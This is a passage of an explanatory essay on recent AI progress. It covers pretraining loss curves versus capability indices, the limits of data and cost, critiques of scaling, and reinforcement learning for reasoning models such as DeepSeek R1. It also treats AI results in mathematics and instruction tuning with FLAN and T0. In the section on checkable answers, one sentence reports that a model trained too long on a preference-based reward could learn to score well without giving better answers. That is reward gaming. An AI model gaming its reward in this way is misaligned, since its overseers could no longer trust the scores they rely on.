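OpenAI's curve is therefore strong evidence that its base models got better at code, reasonable evidence that they got better at text in general, and weak evidence that they improved equally across subjects. A loss figure also doesn't show which skills a model has at that loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The same was true of GPT-3.

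### Why the loss curve bent

The simplest explanation is a backlog at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued and its supply of chips grew. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it could apply two years of improvements and a lot of spare computing power almost at once. Five or six months passed between the model OpenAI called Spud, from about March 2026, and GPT-6.2. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so there was time for at least one more increase in scale. gw thinks any other explanation should be judged against this one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

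OpenAI's executives had described the situation similarly before anyone outside had seen the curve. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that, at the launch of GPT-5.5, Pachocki promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model completed a two-year research effort.

Anthropic's figures also fit a backlog peculiar to OpenAI, because Anthropic's loss curve bends less. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to METR, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster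 in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's curve bends at all.

Better algorithms are another possible explanation for the bend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which all imply that the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of about three or four each year. But steady progress produces a steady slope, so algorithms can explain a bend only if they started to improve faster or many improvements took effect together.

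The second possibility is hard to separate from scaling because some methods give large gains only in large runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, a new network design saves about 10% in a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. A company that stopped enlarging its runs would get little from such a method until it started enlarging them again, and the gains from size and from the algorithm would then arrive at the same time.

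The most consequential explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and thought that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as its fastest earlier pace and AI's contribution can plausibly explain the doubling.

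The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary explanation for the same data, which is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they weren't good enough then. The slope of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that Anthropic's data also fit a single jump when the company moved to the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, does think AI labour has sped up research, but attributes part of the gain to progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning.

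Even if AI assistance doubled the speed of research at OpenAI too, the loss curve would become only about twice as steep, and it became at least four times as steep. So the backlog, including algorithms that needed scale to be useful, is probably the main cause of OpenAI's bend. AI assistance may well have contributed, and it is one possible explanation for the smaller bend at Anthropic.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses plotted against computing power instead of dates. This would be a better test, but it needs data that OpenAI's chart doesn't contain. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, scale would explain the fall in loss, and if they lay well below it, the algorithms or the training text must have improved. The plot couldn't identify the effect of AI-assisted research, though, because gains from that research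 would look like any other improvement in algorithms.

### Why ECI did not bend

Benchmark scores show no clear acceleration to match this steep fall in loss. The best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year, since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. From December 2025 to June 2026 it rose from 155.1 to 162.5, an annual rate of about 15 points. METR's capability index also had no break in trend in early 2026.

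Benchmark scores were already rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI found that separate trends for models with and without reasoning training best fit three of four capability measures. Models with reasoning training started higher and improved two to three times as fast. GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4 even though its base model was about as good at prediction, and GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4.5. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also greatly raised capabilities but barely changed the loss.

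This is partly a result of how loss is measured. OpenAI and Anthropic measure it on base models, before reinforcement learning begins. The measurement also doesn't allow a model to reason before it answers, whereas a benchmark may allow it to write thousands of tokens of reasoning about one problem.

In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich based an explanation on this difference. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, and that OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they benefited from this skill and how much from a better base model. If reasoning drove most of the gains in 2024 and 2025 and pretraining drove more of them in 2026, overall performance could rise steadily even as the sources of improvement changed.

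The note presents a hypothesis, and METR reviewed it less thoroughly than its full reports. But Epoch AI's 2025 forecast gives a reason to expect such a shift. Epoch AI expected the easy early gains from reasoning training to run out at about the time that large pretraining runs became affordable again. The hypothesis should also be testable. If it is correct and researchers give every model the same small allowance of output tokens, scores should rise faster in 2026 than before.

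Neither scale has natural units, so an extra 5 points of ECI may not represent the same improvement at 160 as at 130, and a trend that is straight on one scale could bend on another.

Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress is not explained by lower loss. Among his 19 open models, those with equally good base models scored 6.9 ECI points higher for each year later they were released. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the improvement came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov doesn't know whether the proportion is similar for the leading closed models. If it is, larger and better pretraining runs account for a good deal of recent general capability, but people who judge the scaling route by benchmark scores are also crediting it with gains from a second kind of training.

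### Limits of data and cost

A standard approximation is that a training run takes six operations per parameter for each training token. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 operations needs about 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens, around 190 times as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Because parameters and text grow together, each further hundredfold increase in computing requires ten times as much text. Newer network designs change the exact numbers, but developers cannot keep finding ten times as much good text.

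Epoch AI lists high-quality text among the possible bottlenecks and mentions that a large model could write training data for a smaller one. More efficient training also helps. Magic says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the computing power, for roughly $0.5 million, and then trained a better one for about $4 million. It estimates that reaching the same level with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost over $100 million. OpenAI's falling loss is evidence that a shortage of text had not stopped progress in pretraining by late 2026, although its chart doesn't show what data the newer models were trained on.

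Money is a softer limit, but companies can't sustain the pace of growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 for long. You calculates that releasing a model with 100 times the computing power every two years would require companies to expand their capacity tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years would still require roughly a fivefold annual expansion. Companies also need chips to serve customers. By one estimate in Transformer's article, 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to running its models for users. The final training run is a modest part of OpenAI's yearly spending on computing power for research and development, which Epoch AI put at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected at $9 billion for 2025.

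Spending more doesn't guarantee a better model either. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, and Epoch AI thinks it cost around $500 million. It scored 146.9 on the ECI in July 2025, close to the best model's score but no higher, and GPT-5 passed it a month later. Some people in the industry suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithms.

### The case against scaling alone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in 2024 that scaling alone had virtually no chance of leading to AGI. They thought people had misread the research on scaling and inferred more predictability than it supports. They also believed that developers were already near the limit of high-quality text and faced market pressure to build smaller models.

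The argument about predictability has held up. Loss still follows smooth curves, but these didn't allow anyone to foresee that major mathematical results would start at a loss of about 0.76. The pressure towards smaller models was real in 2025 but temporary. The main claim is hard to test because no leading developer relies on scaling alone any more. GPT-5.5's 21-point lead over GPT-4.5 suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor were right about what larger pretraining runs could do by themselves, but it doesn't support anyone who took them to mean that language models were close to their ceiling.

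Sutskever credited nearly all progress to big experiments in 2017, but has since come to a related view. He now divides the history of the field into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, after which it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him alongside several researchers who have left large AI companies to try something else.

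The best evidence for Sutskever's view that the age of scaling ended in 2025 is that OpenAI's pretraining stalled for two years, even though the company had plenty of money and ambition, and that, by Brockman's account, progress resumed because of research. But that research went into training larger language models more effectively, and it made scaling productive again. If the backlog explanation is right, the 2026 loss curve reflects both research and scaling, and doesn't support the view that the age of scaling had ended.

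Yann LeCun raises a more fundamental objection, about what text can teach. LeCun developed the type of network that phone cameras and medical scanners still use, and left Meta to found AMI Labs, which reportedly raised $1 billion. In July 2026, he told an audience in Paris that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not reach real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He argued that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

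LeCun wants to build world models, which learn from video and other observations how the world changes and what an action will lead to. His design, JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts how that summary will change, instead of predicting every pixel of the next image. This lets it ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree. A robot using a version built by Meta moved objects it had never encountered when commanded to. A system like this could try out actions in its own model before taking them, which might greatly reduce the experience it needs. Learner drivers in Florida have to log only 50 supervised hours before their test, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

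One reply is that learning to predict text can produce a world model. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and found that its internal activity represented the position of the pieces. In a later experiment, however, a network learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map implied by its internal activity was full of impossible routes. A model can evidently predict very well without understanding what it is predicting, though its predictions may fail when conditions change, such as when a road closes.

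The 2026 results weaken LeCun's position on reasoning. Models built on text prediction have produced major mathematics and worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, which is more than most people mean by handling symbols well. The results don't settle his point about the physical world, because proofs and grid games are both made of symbols. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big new ideas.

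No one has yet shown that world models are the missing idea. Oliver Cameron, whose startup Odyssey builds them, describes today's general-purpose versions as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They will need far more data to improve. The best kind is first-person video of everyday tasks, so startups now pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

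## Reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers

A base model can often solve a hard mathematics problem in a small share of its attempts. If a program can check the answer, developers can let the model try many times and train it to produce more responses like the successful ones. This is called reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, and it is the main technique behind reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but gave few details of its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method when it released R1 in January 2025, so R1 is the better guide to how such models learn.

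### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it from the V3 base model directly with reinforcement learning, without first having it imitate worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward. In mathematics the final result had to match the known one, and in competitive programming the code had to pass a set of tests. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

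The training algorithm, called group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the others to the same question. It calculates an advantage A for each answer from its reward r:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so the algorithm reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

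If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer about 28% of the time. With a 0.01% chance, only about one group in 600 does.

Two further rules keep training stable. The algorithm limits how much one update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek renewed every 400 steps. The training doesn't grade the individual steps of an answer, so if a correct solution contains a mistake that the model later fixed, it reinforces the mistake as much as the fix. Useful habits stand out only over a very large number of answers. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training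 and went over its set of questions 1.6 times. The supply of questions with known answers is limited, which is one reason some researchers have models write their own problems.

### What R1 learned

On the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high school students, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average human competitor's score.

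The answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step. Some of the gain came from allowing longer answers. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps.

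R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For the full R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek then had this model write many answers and kept the best. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek combined these with examples from other kinds of tasks and fine-tuned again on the resulting 800,000 or so samples. A final stage of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well as reasoning.

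### GPT-4o and o3

Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3 an ECI score of 133.1. R1, released less than a month later on the same base model, scores 139.7. OpenAI's models show a larger gain. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison, which uses OpenAI's published losses. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a pretraining loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137.

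On Epoch AI's own version, GPT-4o scores about 129 and o3 about 147, a gap of 18 points instead of 22. At the pace of models without reasoning training, that gain would still take about three years, but o3 came out only 11 months after GPT-4o.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of this gain to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. OpenAI may have changed other parts of post-training, and o3 generates far more tokens per problem than GPT-4o. The effect of the extra tokens is hard to separate from that of the training, because the models learned to use them well through reinforcement learning. A fairer test would let GPT-4o use more computing power too, for example by trying each problem many times.

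### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested openly available models using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 2% success rate per attempt, that chance is 73% in 64 attempts and 99% in 256.

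Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 everywhere. But as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook the trained ones on all the mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Even a trained model that started nearly 30 points ahead on the AIME eventually fell behind.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves one problem 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 11%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one. Yue and colleagues found this kind of narrowing as training progressed, with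 pass@1 rising while pass@256 fell.

Some of the base models' correct answers could be lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had solved 25 problems that it usually failed, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. The same was true of five out of six AIME problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. The base models also did better with many tries on programming problems, where guessing doesn't pass a full set of tests. Their prompts contained no worked examples, which would probably have helped them.

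Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, however, did extend the range of problems it could solve. They thought larger training runs, better exploration and tasks with many steps might change the result for reinforcement learning.

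Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of problems, and found that it could then solve some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. Yue and colleagues' account rules out such gains, although these came from deliberately extended training rather than the usual method.

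The two sides also mean slightly different things by "new ability". A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the base model can in principle produce any solution, but some are too rare to find. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps and the base model takes each with a probability of 1%. In 256 tries, it would have about a 92% chance of finding any given step, but it would take all three together only once in a million tries on average. If training raises each probability to 50%, the model solves the problem one time in eight. Somebody could say that training brought out what was already there, since the base model could find each step, but for anyone who wants the problem solved, this is a new ability.

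### A scaling law for both stages of training

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can fully search a large model's pretraining data, or see how the model rated every alternative at each step. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to avoid this problem. They pretrained models of 5 million to a billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them on chess puzzles with the same reinforcement learning algorithm as DeepSeek. The model got a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was correct. They used separate positions for pretraining, post-training and testing, so a model couldn't have memorised the test.

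On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also often reinforced a wrong move that the model already favoured. These two effects partly cancel, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved in the larger models while pass@1 kept rising.

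Shen and colleagues count the promoted moves as evidence against mere sharpening. But repeated sampling easily finds a move with a 4% probability, so this doesn't contradict the pass@k results. The models also got better at considering more candidate moves but not at looking further ahead, and they still struggled with solutions longer than five moves. In chess at least, reinforcement learning was weakest on long solutions, where it could most clearly have added new abilities.

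The study's other result is a formula for how the two stages of training work together. For a model with N parameters, D pretraining tokens and a pretraining loss of L, the share of puzzles it solves on one attempt after reinforcement learning is:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Here C is the computing power used for reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at C₀, and it rises as the pretraining loss falls. The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, and it rises mainly with the amount of pretraining data. If a model scores 40% at C₀ and g is 8 points, it scores 48% with ten times the computing power and 56% with a hundred times.

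The formula fit the results closely. At the largest amount of reinforcement learning, the models' ranking by pretraining loss almost exactly matched their ranking by final score, with a correlation of 0.99. Shen and colleagues present the formula only for the range they studied, and it can't hold indefinitely because scores level off as they approach 100%. They found a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

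The formula reconciles two facts that seem to conflict. Pachocki holds that most methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates, and in the chess models pretraining did determine both how good a model was after reinforcement learning and how fast it improved. Yet GPT-4o and o3 have the same loss and very different abilities, as the formula predicts for models with different amounts of reinforcement learning. The formula also implies that developers should divide their computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Starting reinforcement learning early from a weak base model wasted computing power, and for the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

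### The cost of learning from rewards

Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to teach a model. He starts with how much information a model can get from each step of training. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so seeing the next token gives it at most about 16 bits. That drops to about 11 bits once a model knows how common each token is, and it keeps falling as the model improves.

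A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, and R1-Zero could write 32,768 tokens in an attempt. The same amount of pretraining text would contain around 43,000 bits at GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code, about 1.3 bits per token. The reward provides even less information when the outcome is predictable, averaging only 0.14 bits on a problem that the model solves 2% of the time. The gap is wider still for multi-step tasks with tools, where one attempt may run for hours before anything is checked.

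Some bits are more useful than others, though. Many of those 43,000 bits describe details like the name a programmer happened to give a variable, and some are random, so no model could learn to predict them. Because the single bit from a reward indicates whether the answer was right, a method with so little information per token could take OpenAI from GPT-4o to o3.

Ord's argument matters more for future training. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about the same gain, as in the chess models, the early increases take little extra computing power because developers start from a small amount. When pretraining used 100 times as much computing power as post-training, a tenfold increase in post-training raised the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. By late 2026, the total had not yet become enormous, at least at Anthropic.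 Faisal reports that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed under the old pattern of pretraining.

Past benchmark scores fit this picture reasonably well. Epoch AI found that the pace of improvement on its index rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Anthropic's progress sped up about a year later, which nostalgebraist attributes to the same cause. The staggered timing is the strongest support for this argument, because a quirk in the index should have affected both companies at once.

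The dates don't match exactly. Epoch AI's break comes five months before the o1 preview, although its early data are uncertain. Anthropic's models were already gaining from post-training before their scores began rising faster in late 2025. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, and 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. So Anthropic's later speed-up would have to come from using much more reinforcement learning, not from starting to use it. If so, the faster pace could fade as further increases become expensive, unless better base models or algorithms make up for it.

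### Transfer beyond mathematics and code

R1-Zero also did well on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so working step by step evidently helps in other subjects with definite answers. How much of this performance is transfer depends on what was in its training questions, and many science problems are partly mathematics. The model remained weak at writing and at open-ended factual questions, which DeepSeek-AI blamed on the narrow focus of its training. The full R1 needed additional examples of other tasks to do well at them.

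Better evidence of breadth came in December 2024 from ARC-AGI-1, the original coloured-grid puzzles. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's announcement that o3 had scored 75.7% on puzzles that were not public, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. It reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet, who had long doubted that language models could adapt to new tasks, said o3 showed an ability to do so that no GPT model had shown before. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, so the format was not new to it. On Chollet's scale, solving the non-public puzzles is therefore closer to handling new problems of a familiar kind than to handling an entirely new kind of task.

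The ECI can't show how far the gains spread either. Epoch AI fits the index to 59 benchmarks, and eight of the 13 that it runs itself test mathematics or programming. These subjects are the easiest to train on because developers can check answers automatically. The outside benchmarks in the index are more varied, but part of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 must reflect progress in the subjects that OpenAI trained o3 on.

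### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, progress has gone much further than competition questions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The same month, they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time to solve. A New York Times headline (2026) called the hypothesis "a key tenet of computer science."

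These are unusually clean tests, because no solution could have been in the training text and no developer could have built one in. The AI results also go beyond finding counterexamples, which might seem the easiest way for a machine to settle a conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

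Reinforcement learning does not fully explain OpenAI's first major results, because the model behind them also had a pretraining loss of about 0.76, far below o3's 0.90. This fits the chess formula, in which a better base model both starts higher and gains more from the same amount of reinforcement learning.

The proofs don't show whether reinforcement learning adds new ability or brings out ability the model already had. When a program can check every step of a proof, a developer can run a model hundreds of times and keep the one attempt that works. Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, then matters as much as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt does. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, pass@256 is about 99%.

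Most work can't be checked automatically. Someone who asks for 256 drafts of a contract still has to find the good one, and may not learn whether a clause holds up in court until years later. Without an automatic check, a developer training a model has to reward whatever a person or another model prefers. DeepSeek did this for R1's general requests, using a network trained to predict which answers people would find more helpful. It used those rewards for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because over more steps the model could learn to score well without giving better answers.

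## Instruction tuning on many language tasks

To make R1 good at more than mathematics and code, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on examples of many other tasks. This technique, instruction tuning, is older than reasoning models. In 2021, two groups used it to test the multitask route directly. Each trained a language model on dozens of tasks, then measured its performance on kinds of task left out of the training. GPT-3 had practised many tasks implicitly while predicting text, but these researchers chose the training tasks, so they could decide which to hold out.

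### FLAN and held-out clusters

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google, 2021) introduced FLAN, a pretrained model of 137 billion parameters fine-tuned on a mixture of 62 existing datasets. The researchers sorted the datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, reading comprehension and sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that put the task into plain English. Up to three templates reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one.

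FLAN was tested on each cluster using a separate copy trained on none of that cluster's datasets. This is stricter than holding out one dataset, since a model trained on four sets of trivia questions will do well on a fifth. The copy tested on entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) also had no training on paraphrases, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is too similar a task.

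With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on ten it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had examples. These counts use the prompt template that worked best on separate validation questions. FLAN also beat its own base model on most datasets, which is a fairer comparison because GPT-3 was pretrained on a different and smaller corpus.

Extra computing power can't explain the gain, because the tuning covered only about 250 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the pretraining corpus. Wei and colleagues also trained a model on the same tasks without the instructions, giving it only inputs and outputs. The average score on four held-out clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3. Part of that drop may have occurred because this model first received instructions in the test. But a version given the name of the dataset in both training and testing still averaged only 47.0.

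Instruction tuning helped FLAN much less when the test was already a text-prediction problem. FLAN beat the base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun resolution, many of which were written as unfinished sentences.

### From paraphrases to entailment

The other 2021 model, T0, had only 11 billion parameters. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) collected its prompts from 36 contributors and encouraged them to vary the wording. They held out four kinds of task when training a single model.

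One of T0's training datasets contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled as duplicates or not. A made-up example is "How can an adult learn to swim?" paired with "What's the best way for a grown-up to learn swimming?" One template turns each pair into a prompt from a Quora administrator who can merge duplicate questions and asks whether to merge these two. For the swimming pair, the right answer is yes, and training makes the model more likely to give it.

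Entailment was one of the held-out tasks. Suppose the premise is "The museum closes at five every day" and the hypothesis is "The museum is open at eight on Tuesday evening." A template turns them into a question about whether the hypothesis is true if the premise is. The researchers take whichever answer T0 gives the highest probability out of yes, maybe and no, which here should be no. T0 was never trained on a dataset of such questions, but its training gave it a lot of practice at reading a request, comparing pieces of text and choosing from a short list of answers.

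T0 outperformed GPT-3 on every entailment dataset, while its base model did not. Across all four held-out tasks, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. The transfer is a little less impressive than FLAN's because T0's training did include paraphrase tasks. Both tests also use only short problems about written language, so they show much less than, for example, transfer from translation to planning a project would.

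### More tasks and larger models

Adding tasks helped both models. Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters and added the other seven to the training data one at a time. The average held-out score rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at the seventh. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved performance by almost 10% on average, but extra templates for the same dataset made little difference. T0 also improved as its training mixture grew from 39 to 49 and then 55 datasets.

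*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) reports that performance on unseen tasks kept improving as the number of training tasks grew, but stopped improving beyond 64 examples per task. A small model trained on 757 tasks nearly matched a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks, scoring 48.0 against 48.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers.

Researchers later tested this in a more artificial setting, where they could control what counted as a new instruction. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained models to apply rules for rewriting strings of symbols. The models could apply unseen rules once the training rules were varied enough, even with very few examples of each. In a related experiment, *Only-IF* (2024) kept the total at a million examples and changed only the number of distinct instructions. Models trained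 on more than 1,000 instructions generalised well to new ones. These results fit the argument for multitask training that, with enough tasks, a general method becomes simpler than a separate trick for each.

Google then expanded its collection to 1,836 tasks and used it to train Flan-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. To find out when adding tasks stops helping, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, trained smaller models of several sizes on random subsets, from eight tasks up to the full set. Scores on tasks that were always in the training set peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, although larger models peaked later and declined less. Scores on the held-out MMLU exam rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tasks doubled, and only the smallest model peaked before it reached the full set. Longpre and colleagues warned against expecting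 the same returns beyond 1,800 tasks without attention to the tasks' diversity and quality, since adding too many from one source can stop helping.

The evidence on model size is less consistent. Instruction tuning greatly improved FLAN's performance on held-out tasks at 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, whereas a large model had room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

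But T0's method helped even a 3-billion-parameter model. Sanh and colleagues suggest this might be because T0's base model was first trained to fill in missing pieces of text, which they considered more effective pretraining, and because T0's prompts were more varied than FLAN's. So 8 billion parameters is not a general threshold. A larger model can learn more tasks before they interfere with one another, but the size needed to benefit also depends on the model's pretraining and on the tasks.

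### New abilities or better reading of requests

Instruction tuning may raise a model's score on a held-out task that it could already do, by making it better at interpreting the request. Wei and colleagues' FLAN results help test this possibility because they include the base model's scores with worked examples in its prompt. The examples clarify the request without changing the weights.

| Held-out test | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
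|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Difficult entailment questions (ANLI, first round) | 39.6% | 39.0% | 47.7% |

In the first three rows, a few examples helped the base model almost exactly as much as instruction tuning did. The base model could already translate French and recall trivia, so tuning mostly taught it to do these things on request. On entailment, only tuning helped. It could have taught the model a new ability or brought out an existing one that the examples didn't.

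*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) found an even clearer effect of format. A model fine-tuned on instructions stripped of their meaning, leaving only the permitted labels for classification tasks, did almost as well as one trained on the full instructions. After tuning on one example per task, a model answered 43% of unseen classification questions correctly, up from about 13% before tuning, when it often failed to give a permitted label at all. Picking a permitted label at random scored 42.6%.

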